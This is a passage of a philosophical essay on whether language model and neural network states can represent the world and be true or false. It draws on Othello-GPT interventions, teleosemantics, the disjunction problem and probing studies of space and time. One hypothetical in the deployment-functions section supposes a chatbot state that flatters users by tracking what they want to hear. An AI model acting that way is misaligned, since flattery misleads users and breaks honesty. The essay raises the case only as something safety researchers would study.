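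Their own method worked much better on paraphrases, and the edited model's advice to travel to Rome suggests that the change went beyond a single phrase. But the edit did not work in reverse, from Rome to the tower. The proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome concerns both the tower and the city, so anyone who believes it should be able to recall it from either. The edit may have changed something closer to an instruction for what to retrieve when the tower is mentioned. People have a milder version of the same problem when they can name the capital of a country but can't say which country a given capital belongs to. The model may therefore still have had a state about the tower's location, but the failure shows that the edited weights were not the whole of it.

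Harding's requirement that an edit leave other properties alone is also harder to meet here. The correction about Namibia that disturbed an answer about Moscow did not meet it. In Othello, researchers could compare the network's predictions with the complete set of legal moves. No one can list every consequence of a belief about the Eiffel Tower, so even a successful edit always leaves some cases untested.

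### What the encoded board is about

The evidence for both information and use is very strong for Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues' probe has a separate direction for each combination of a square and a label (mine, yours or empty), or 192 in all. A state along one of these directions represents a particular square as having a particular label, which makes it more like a proposition than a Paris feature is. Othello-GPT has enough dimensions to give each combination its own direction, whereas a language model has too few to do this for all its features.

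But the moves so far determine the board, so a vector that carries information about the board also carries information about which sequences of moves could have led to it. The vector might therefore represent the sequence of tokens rather than the board. The impossible positions count against this reading, because the network's predictions closely followed the altered board even though no legal sequence leads to it. A description in terms of squares explains this simply, while one in terms of past moves would have to appeal to a game that could not have taken place. One could still treat each square's state as classifying sequences independently of the other squares, but this seems a roundabout way of describing a board.

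Harding accepts that such rival contents cannot always be separated. If no intervention can change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Yetman also leaves open whether language models represent only features of text or features of the wider world.

Choosing between possible contents is harder for language models because of their task. Whether a move in Othello is legal depends on the board, so tracking the board helps a network predict legal moves. A language model is originally trained to predict text, and information about either the city of Paris or the word "Paris" would help with that. Showing that a model uses a state to predict the next word therefore does not establish whether the state represents the city or the word.

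Information and use also leave it unclear what would make a state false. In Dretske's strict sense, a state carries the information that p only if p is true, so no state can carry false information. On the weaker definition, a state that raises the probability of p can occur when p is false, but this only shows that the connection between them is imperfect. Smoke from a machine, for example, may misleadingly suggest a fire, but the smoke is not false. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's vectors, the network acted as if a white disc were black. To call the altered state false, and not merely unusual, a theory has to explain why its content is still that the disc is black when the disc is white.

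## How an internal state can be wrong

The altered state in Othello-GPT matters because a state can be true in the correspondence sense only if it could also be false. If a state's content were simply whatever was present, the state could never be mistaken, as with Russell's acquaintance. It would correspond to a cat when a cat was present and to a fox when a fox was present, so calling it true would only mean that it had occurred.

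In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) describes a representation as dividing the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would make it false. No possibility would make the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 false, but the system of representation still allows for error, because anyone who has this belief can use the same concepts to form the false belief that 2 + 2 = 5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes error as a mismatch between a state's content and its target, the thing the state is aimed at on a given occasion. If someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat, the target is the paper and the content is *cat*. A theory of content therefore has to determine a state's content independently of its target.

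### Cats and foxes

Suppose a network sorts 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show cats. One unit becomes strongly active for 95 of the cats, 10 foxes and nothing else. It seems natural to say that the unit represents cats, misses 5 of them and misrepresents the 10 foxes as cats.

When the unit fires, the probability that the picture shows a cat is 95/105, or about 0.90, and the probability that it shows a cat or a fox is 1. On Dretske's strict definition, which requires a probability of 1, the firing carries the information that there is a cat or a fox, but not that there is a cat. If a state means what it carries information about, this one means "cat or fox". It is then right all 105 times, and the ten firings on foxes no longer count as errors. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor, who raised it in 1987.

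The weaker definition, which only requires a state to raise a probability, doesn't help. If 50 of the pictures show foxes, the firing raises the probability of a fox from 0.05 to about 0.095, so it also carries the information that there is a fox. Choosing the content with the highest mutual information doesn't help either, for example if the ten foxes that made the unit fire are the only ones photographed at dusk.

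| Proposed content | Mutual information with firing | Wrong firings | Missed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.38 bits | 10 | 5 |
| Cat, or fox at dusk | 0.46 bits | 0 | 5 |
| Picture of the kind that makes this unit fire | 0.48 bits | 0 | 0 |

The highest score goes to a content that the unit can't get wrong.

The problem also arises when researchers interpret real networks. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue for researchers who study the insides of networks, considers a direction that is active for horses and sometimes for cows at night. A researcher might conclude that the direction represents both, when it represents only horses and is sometimes wrong. A list of the inputs that activate it isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Some units that seem to represent several unrelated things may therefore represent only one and sometimes activate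 in error.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor published a solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* entry. He proposed that the wrong causes produce a state only because the right causes do, and not the other way round. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a cleverly painted mule makes someone think of a zebra only because zebras do. If people learned to spot painted mules, zebras would still make them think of zebras.

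On this theory, the unit means "cat" if its response to foxes depends on its response to cats, but not the other way around. Researchers could try to test both parts of this claim by retraining copies of the network. If they trained one copy to ignore foxes, the unit would probably keep most of its responses to cats. The result of training another copy to ignore cats would be harder to interpret. A slight adjustment might leave the unit still firing for foxes, which would suggest that this response never depended on cats, while a drastic one might stop the unit from firing for anything. The theory would have to specify which way of breaking the connection between cats and the unit counts.

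Another difficulty is that cats and foxes probably affect the unit through something their pictures share, such as pointed ears above a narrow face. The unit's responses to cats and foxes then both depend on its response to that pattern, so the theory seems to imply that the unit represents the pattern, not cats. Its response to foxes would then be correct, because their pictures contain the pattern.

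The theory also relies on what would happen in an "intact" perceiver, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes to mean one whose perceptual and cognitive systems function properly. If so, Fodor needs an account of proper functioning, which is the starting point of his main rivals' theories.

### The frog and the pellet

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain content through function. In many of these theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that has stopped still has that function. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it.

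The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past its eyes, including pellets an experimenter throws. Papineau's general scheme applies to this case.

1. A state R occurs in the frog's visual system.
2. The frog's prey-catching system responds with a behaviour B, a snap of the tongue.
3. That system has a purpose E, to feed the frog, because feeding the frog's ancestors is what preserved it.
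4. The content of R is the condition C under which B achieves E. A snap feeds the frog only if there is food in that place, so R means that there is food there.

When the frog snaps at a pellet, R occurs but C does not hold, so R is false. Ruth Millikan, who developed this approach in the 1980s, calls the system that uses a state its consumer. In her theory, the consumer's needs, not the state's usual causes, determine the state's content.

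This allows a state to be wrong most of the time. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm mainly in response to clouds and aeroplanes. The call still means "eagle", because looking up is useful only when there is an eagle. Similarly, a unit that fired for 10 cats and 95 foxes could still have the function of detecting cats.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

Not everyone agrees that the frog's state means "food". *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies are small, dark flying things, then detecting flies and detecting small, dark flying things look like the same function, so evolution could not have favoured one over the other. But when the frog meets something unusual, whether its state is wrong can depend on which of these contents the state has.

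| Content of the frog's state | Fly | Edible beetle | Moving pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | True | False | False |
| There is food | True | True | False |
| There is a small, dark, moving thing | True | True | True |

Karen Neander defended the last of these. *Seeing Past Causes*, by Collier, gives her 2017 definition: a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect a frog's eye, but the fly's nutritional value doesn't. On this view, the frog sees the pellet correctly and then eats something it shouldn't. The state would be false if, say, a fault in the eye produced it when nothing was moving. Neander's view fits the usual scientific account of vision, in which an animal represents an object's visible features before any invisible ones.

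Millikan's view has a stranger consequence, which Paul Pietroski illustrated with imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives the kimu a brain state that they enjoy and that red things cause. Each morning they climb a hill to see something red, and so happen to avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it kept kimu away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf nearby. Millikan accepts this result, even though the kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

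Nicholas Shea's theory starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system reliably produces and that have been stabilised by evolution, by learning from feedback or by contributing to the system's survival. A state's content is what helps explain how the system achieves these outcomes, and misrepresentation helps explain its failures. If the frog's task is to get food, the theory probably favours something close to Millikan's answer, because a pellet doesn't feed the frog even when it is in the right place.

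The dispute is still open. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to resolve it since 1990. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argued that no theory based on information or function assigns content as precise as people assume. A correspondence theorist can accept some imprecision. If nothing determines whether the frog's state means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", the state is true of a fly and false of an empty patch of air, but neither definitely true nor definitely false of a pellet.

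### Training as the source of functions

Networks did not evolve by natural selection, so their functions would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from training. Suppose engineers trained the cat network on labelled pictures. Each time the unit's firing led to the answer "cat" for a picture labelled "fox", the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make this less likely. The unit now responds to cats because doing so reduced the network's error. Responding to foxes increased the error, and the unit still does it only because training was imperfect. Its function is therefore to detect cats, and the ten times it fired for foxes were mistakes.

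Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to satisfy teleosemantics. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce error, but they consider this difference irrelevant because both processes set a standard for success. They seem to be right, especially since Papineau, Dretske and Shea all allow functions to come from an individual's learning.

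But a training history can leave a unit's function unclear. If the training pictures included no foxes, a unit that detected cats or foxes would have done just as well as one that detected only cats, so training could not have favoured either. Training also directly rewards agreement with the labels, even when they are wrong, so if the people who labelled the pictures had called some foxes cats, training would have rewarded the unit for firing at those foxes.

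Language models complicate the question because developers train them in several stages. Developers first train them to predict text, then often adjust them using a second network that scores their answers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) suggests that this training history may set the standards for a model's success. A state might have acquired one function in the first stage and another in the second. Harding adds that developers also abandon less successful models, which is a form of selection among whole models. Whether training on text can produce functions that concern anything beyond text is a separate issue.

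Othello-GPT is a simpler case. It was trained to predict the next move, and its later layers use the encoded board to do so. In Papineau's scheme, R could be the activity that marks the disc on E6 as "mine", B its effect on the predicted moves, and E a correct prediction. C is then the condition that the disc belongs to the player about to move. When researchers produced R artificially on a board where the disc was the opponent's, C did not hold, so the state was false. The network also makes such errors without interference, when one of its local rules records the wrong owner for a disc.

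*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to have contents, because it assumes a system already organised to use them. At the start of training, a network's later layers do indeed make no organised use of the board. But some activity could correlate slightly with a disc, later weights could make slight use of that correlation, and each could gradually strengthen the other. In any case, the paper accepts that teleosemantics can determine content within a system that already works, which is all the Othello example needs.

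### The same weights by chance

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. This Swampman would behave like an ordinary person but would have no evolutionary history and would never have learned anything. Similarly, a program that picks weights at random could in principle pick exactly those of Othello-GPT. The chance network would make the same predictions as the trained one, and every probe and intervention would give the same results. But no process selected its states for anything, so if functions come only from history, its states have no content and can't be true or false. A copy of the trained network's file is different, because its weights result from the original's training.

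Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says such theories are controversial because of this dependence on history. Their defenders generally accept that exact duplicates can differ in content. Similarly, a perfect duplicate of a banknote isn't money if no bank issued it. However, nobody uses a banknote's status as money to explain how the paper behaves, whereas content is supposed to help explain what a network does. It would be odd if the trained network predicted an illegal move because it misrepresented E6, while the chance network went through the same physical steps and misrepresented nothing.

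Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content but thinks it would acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. Landau and Keren see this as a promising approach for AI models. The approach helps less with a network whose weights stay fixed after training, because it no longer learns in that way. But if people kept the chance network running because it predicted well, its success would contribute to its survival, which is another of Shea's stabilising processes.

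A reader who commented on the forum dialogue proposed explaining mistakes without appealing to purposes. On this view, taking a cow for a horse at night is a mistake because it leads to false predictions, such as that a torch will reveal a horse. This would treat the trained network and the chance network alike. But a prediction must have content to be false, so the proposal only moves the problem from the original state to the prediction. It works best where people already agree on what the output means, as they do with moves in Othello.

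### Functions from designers and users

People can also use a network for a task it wasn't trained for. Suppose a farmer connects the cat network to an alarm that protects hens from cats and foxes. The unit is wrong by the standard of its training whenever it fires for a fox, but those firings are correct for the farmer's purpose. The farmer would count it as wrong when it doesn't fire for 40 of the foxes and five of the cats.

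*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that content in AI systems depends on what people design, deploy or use the systems to do, rather than on training. It calls this a system's *deployment function*. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text. A component's deployment function is whatever it does to help the system perform its function. If a component has the function of carrying information about some condition and fails to, it misrepresents that condition.

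Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers don't know what the components of a trained network do and so can't intend them to do anything in particular. The reply in the abstract uses the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates was the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do that.

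The proposal suits researchers who look inside networks, since they usually want to know why a model fails at its current task rather than what its training rewarded. It also implies that the chance network has content as soon as someone uses it to predict Othello moves.

The main weakness of appealing to deployment functions is that the content is borrowed. These functions depend on people's intentions, which are already about things, so they can't explain where aboutness comes from. Borrowed content can still correspond to the facts, though. The sentence "Paris is in France" also gets its content from people, and it is still true because of where Paris is.

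Borrowed content can also change without any change in the network. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. The strip measures temperature because people use the thermostat that way, and it would seem to lose this function if they used it for something else. If the farmer shared the camera and network with a neighbour looking for a lost cat, the same firing in response to a fox would be true for the farmer and false for the neighbour. A defender could say the state is true or false only relative to a use, but then it has no truth value of its own.

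The proposal has more difficulty with unwanted behaviour. Suppose a state in a chatbot tracks what the user would like to hear and leads the chatbot to flatter them. The state doesn't help answer factual questions, so unless the company also wants flattery, it has no deployment function and therefore no content. Yet safety researchers would like to interpret states like this. The state could still have a training function if the people who scored the chatbot's answers preferred flattering ones. Deployment functions therefore seem more useful as an addition to training functions than as a replacement.

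### Should misrepresentation be a criterion?

Harding requires that misrepresentation be possible because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same requirement. In Harding's invented example, engineers have adapted BERT, an early language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can represent a noun as a verb. Misrepresenting parts of speech differs from not representing them, in which case the activations would carry no information about them.

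In Harding's test, the researcher corrects the activation vector so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and controls for other properties as in the test for use. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

The test depends on a standard for better and worse outputs, which Harding takes from the task under study. In the cat network, a researcher could turn off the unit when it responds to a fox. This would improve the network's answer to "Is this a cat?" but make the farmer's alarm worse. The test can therefore confirm an error relative to a task, but it can't show which task should set the standard.

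Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the criteria because accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but a map that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a kind of representation but can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

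These examples show that success and truth don't always go together, but they don't show that something can be a representation if it can't be wrong. The highway map is useful despite being wrong about the other streets, so it can be wrong. Knowledge can't be false because the word applies only to true beliefs, but the belief itself could have been false. Teleosemantics can also allow for lucky success. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets a drink, but its belief about the stream fails to guide it to water there, as it was supposed to.

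Yetman may still be right that researchers can establish that a state represents something without a separate test for misrepresentation. But anyone who calls the state true has to say what would make it false.

### Misrepresentation and malfunction

A network can give a wrong answer without misrepresenting anything. Suppose the cat network answers "cat" for a picture of a fox. If the unit fired and the later layers responded as they do for cats, the unit misrepresented the fox. If the unit did not fire and a faulty connection after it produced the answer, the unit's state was correct and the network malfunctioned. Harding's correction test can distinguish these cases, because silencing the unit would fix the answer only in the first.

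Damaging an internal state is different from making it misrepresent something. If random noise replaced Othello-GPT's vectors, its predictions would probably not fit any board. But when researchers changed one disc in the encoded board, the network's predictions fit the altered board almost perfectly. This is good evidence of misrepresentation, since the later layers processed the state as they would if its content were true.

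Misrepresentation may also occur when every part is working normally. The frog's eyes and tongue do just what they evolved to do when it snaps at a pellet. Harding similarly allows that a change in the kind of inputs a network receives can cause incorrect representations, even when the layers that produce them have no fault. Harding notes that philosophers who follow Neander usually deny that such cases are misrepresentations, because they think a false state always involves some failure in the system that produced it.

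A version of the disjunction problem remains even when researchers understand the network's processing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a task in which a system is given two shapes and two faces and must decide whether the shapes are the same, whether the faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. Suppose a network does this correctly except that, for one non-matching pair, it enters the state it normally enters for matching pairs. One could say that the network represents sameness and is wrong about this pair, or that it represents, without error, the property of being either the same or this particular pair.

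The second description is more accurate about what the network does, so the first needs some other advantage. The paper suggests that the first may be simpler and may better predict how the network will respond to new inputs, such as arrows instead of faces. If the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it, that also favours the first.

These considerations work well for isolated mistakes but less well for regular ones. If a cat-detecting unit also fired for every fox at dusk, "cat, or fox at dusk" would predict its activity better than "cat". But if the engineers had labelled such foxes correctly in training, the unit's function would still be to detect cats. Function should count for more than predictive fit here, because otherwise a network could never make the same mistake consistently.

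## Shared structure between activations and the world

Any content the cat unit has depends on what that single unit does, but a dot on a map gets much of its significance from its position relative to other dots. If the dot for Lyon is below the dot for Paris, the map shows Lyon as south of Paris. Activation vectors also have positions relative to one another, so a network might represent the world as a map does, through a structure that its states share with things outside it.

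### Relation-preserving maps

Let X be a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and let Y be a set of outside things with a relation S. A structural correspondence is a mapping f that pairs each state in X with a thing in Y so that, for any two states x₁ and x₂,

R(x₁, x₂) if and only if S(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If each thing in Y is also paired with exactly one state, the mapping is an isomorphism.

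Suppose a unit in a neural network has an activity of 0.2 when the input is about the storming of the Bastille, 0.5 when it is about the outbreak of the First World War and 0.9 when it is about the first Moon landing. We can map these activities to the years 1789, 1914 and 1969. The mapping preserves order, since lower activities go with earlier years, but it doesn't preserve spacing, since the gap between activities grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while the gap between years shrinks from 125 to 55. A correspondence always concerns particular relations, so states that match the world in one respect may not match it in another.

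This applies the view of Russell and the early Wittgenstein, that a truth shares a structure with its fact, to many states at once. It also avoids Russell's difficulty with the extra word "precedes" in "A precedes B", because the activities 0.2 and 0.5 are related without a third item to express the relation.

### Too many matches

The same three activities also match many other things. Any three people of different heights, for example, can be put in the same order. If a shared structure were enough for representation, the unit would represent all of these people as well as the years.

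The mathematician Max Newman published a more general version of this objection in 1928, in response to Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so we can define an ordering on any three things, such as a teapot, the Moon and Julius Caesar. We can define a relation that holds only between the teapot and the Moon, the teapot and Caesar, and the Moon and Caesar. If we map 0.2 to the teapot, 0.5 to the Moon and 0.9 to Caesar, this relation matches the order of the activities. The claim that the activities share a structure with something in the world therefore implies only that the world contains at least three things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

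Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from around 1980, raises a problem even if we already know which things the states are about. Suppose the activities are about the three years and all the comparisons among them are true. We can then map 0.2 to 1914, 0.5 to 1969 and 0.9 to 1789, and let "lower than" stand for a relation that holds between 1914 and 1969, 1914 and 1789, and 1969 and 1789. Every comparison that was true is still true, although each activity now stands for a different year. Putnam showed that we can change what the words of a whole language refer to in the same way, without changing the truth value of any sentence.

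David Lewis replied that some relations, such as "earlier than", are more natural than others, and that an acceptable interpretation has to favour them over arbitrary lists of pairs. This requirement excludes the teapot and the reshuffled years, but not the heights, because "shorter than" is just as natural a relation as "earlier than".

Accidental matches become rarer as structures get larger. A random ordering of three items has a one in six chance of being right, while a random ordering of ten has a one in 3,628,800 chance. But some unwanted matches are systematic. The page numbers of a history textbook follow the order of the events it describes, so any states that match the order of the events also match the order of the pages.

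### Exploitation and place cells

Most philosophers who base representation on structure therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that it succeeds at some task because its states match the things in question. The usual example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell there is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections and tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the rat's surroundings.

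According to several models of navigation, the rat's brain uses this match to plan routes. Before the rat sets off, its brain can find the shortest route by following the strong connections from the cell for its present location to the cell for its goal. If the cells for two places on opposite sides of a wall were strongly connected, the rat might plan a route through the wall and fail to reach its goal. The rat's success depends on how well the connections match the places, and a match with the heights of three people, even a perfect one, doesn't affect it.

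Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea in dividing exploitation into two requirements. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states. Slight differences in colour between neurons, for example, might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the colours. Second, the match must help explain success. Distances in a frog's neural activation space might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to distances in that space, the asteroids have nothing to do with whether it catches flies.

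Newman objected that structural correspondence is trivial, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure. Requiring that a system use the correspondence to succeed answers this objection, since an arbitrary list of pairs wouldn't explain why the system succeeds. Putnam argued that we can reshuffle what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. His argument is less of a threat to place cells because they don't rely on structure alone. Each cell becomes active when the animal is in a certain place, which connects it causally with that place and not with the others.

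### Inherited matches

Iwan Williams argues that a match between a language model's states and the world is not enough to show that the states represent the world. The match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with some other structure that resembles the world, as with the textbook's page numbers. For a language model, the obvious candidate for this other structure is the statistics of text. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar contexts, so a model that captured only how people use "turquoise" and "navy" would also have states that match the colours.

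To decide between the world and the text, he proposes changing the geometry of a model's activation space to match one of them more closely, and then seeing which change most improves the model's performance by the standard it was trained on. This requires cases in which the world and the text differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja".

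### Colours and directions

In an early search for such matches, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the vectors for colour terms in three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) with CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system based on how people perceive colour. They found modest but statistically significant matches using two different methods. Terms for similar colours tended to have nearby vectors, although the models had learned only from text.

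Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that tested what GPT-3 could do with such a structure. When the prompt paired some shades of red with their numerical colour codes, the model could name shades of blue from their codes. In another task, the prompt showed grids of zeros containing a single 1 and gave the direction of the 1. After examples with only northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could identify southerly and westerly ones.

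GPT-3 adapted just as smoothly to rotated grids, where the usual names for the directions no longer fitted. This is good evidence that it had learned how the directions are related and not just memorised answers. It also illustrates Putnam's point. If the same structure fits the rotated grid as well as the ordinary one, the structure can't determine which direction is north, and GPT-3 had to get that from the examples in the prompt.

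### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside a language model. They entered names such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra" into existing Llama-2 and Pythia models and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these vectors to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a date, and tested the probes on other names. The table gives the results in R², the share of variation a probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

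| What the probe predicted | Names in the dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location, places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location, places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
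| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The probes were tested on names left out of their training, and the data included tens of thousands of names, so the result cannot be a coincidence. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which suggests that the information is easy to extract.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised another worry, that the model might have a separate feature for each country and no geometry. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates during training and place every city at the centre of its country. To check this, they left one country out of the probes' training data and tested the probes on places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the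 largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes generally put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the geometry belongs to the model, because features for larger groups of countries could produce the same result.

### How much word associations explain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, directly tested the rival explanation from text, using vectors that involve no language model. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words a word tends to occur with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. A further test used vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people with the same name. The table covers only names with an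 article vector.

| Source of the vectors | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Words unrelated to geography can carry geographical information. For instance, the vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for places further west are closer to those for the names of American universities.

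Llama-2's advantage came mostly from placing locations in the right country. A predictor that knew only the country and always guessed its average location scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.36 and 0.24). When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training, Llama-2's vectors gave worse predictions than guessing the average location. These results weaken the claim that the model has a detailed map, but they don't rule out a connection to geography, since it is also a fact about the world that Lyon is in France. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations.

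The associations themselves need explaining, though. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that words for nearby times or places occur together more often. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of two words and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur together, they assume that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(dᵢⱼ),

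where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two times or places and C is some function of that distance alone. For the months, this assumption fits the text of Wikipedia well. They proved that word vectors learned from such statistics must arrange the months in a circle. Leaving out some finer ripples, the position of month number m is

(a cos 30m°, a sin 30m°),

where a is the radius. Neighbouring months are then about 0.52a apart, and January and July are 2a apart. December is next to January, which it couldn't be on a straight line. Language models have the same circle, along with a curve for historical years. The vectors for the American states also vary gradually across the map. Karkada and colleagues found these patterns from the main directions in which the vectors vary, without giving a probe any coordinates, so in these cases the geometry can't have come from the probe.

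They then deleted from the statistics every record of two months occurring together. The word vectors still formed a circle in the correct order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The best explanation is that the seasons affect what people write about. If so, the vectors' match with the text is also an indirect match with the yearly cycle that shaped the text. This explains how the match arose, but it doesn't show whether a model uses it.

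### Moving a state around the map

Interventions can test whether a model uses a match between its activations and the world. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They changed a city's vector in the middle of the network so that a probe placed the city closer to its true coordinates or further away, then had the model complete a sentence about which country the city is in. Moving the probe's estimate further away reduced accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, while moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. They suggest the gain was small because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

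The large drop may only reflect damage to the vectors. Moving a city to a particular wrong place is a more informative test. When Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's vector towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, a classifier reading the model's last layer gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan and China. This would be expected if the model used the positions, but the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer. Iwan Williams adds that the experiment did not compare the vectors' match to geography with their match to word statistics, and that it scored the model by whether its answers were true, although the model was trained only to predict text.

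Experiments with dates have produced clearer results. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in Llama-2-7B whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and ended "was written in 19", and fixed the unit's activity at various levels. This was enough to change the decade the model predicted for every work they tried. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and found that the same model arranges their dates along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Adding vectors that followed this curve could make the model name a year Modell had chosen in advance. The model's answer depends on the state's position, so a correct answer depends on a correct position, which comes close to what exploitation requires.

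Activations also seem to share structure with the arrangement of objects. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a three-dimensional part of activation space that encodes where objects are relative to one another. Pushing vectors along its axes changed the model's description in the intended way in 74.3% of cases overall, and in all 100 cases for "above".

Models can also use relations between vectors, not just single positions. Iwan Williams discusses work by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, who found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often produced their capitals too, such as Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia. Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the model's only method.

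Even a successful intervention may not settle which of two structures a model's states match. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used prompts of the form "In [year], there", with years from 1000 to 4000, and found a small part of the activation vector that influences whether the model continues in the past or the future tense. Replacing this part with the one from a different year changed the tense. But in the early layers, the replacement also worked more than 90% of the time when it came from a four-digit number that wasn't used as a year. The states could therefore stand for years or for numbers that look like years, since both have the same order. The effect on tense is evidence that they stand for years, because only a year can be past or future. But the early layers may represent only the number, which later layers then use as a date.

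### Truth and accuracy

Suppose the network with activities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 uses their match with the three years. If we scale the activities so that 0.2 falls on 1789 and 0.9 on 1969, then 0.5 falls on 1866, which is 48 years too early for the outbreak of the First World War. It may seem odd to call this state simply false, since accuracy can come in degrees. A map that misplaces a town by two kilometres is less accurate than one that misplaces it by one, but more accurate than one that puts it in the wrong country.

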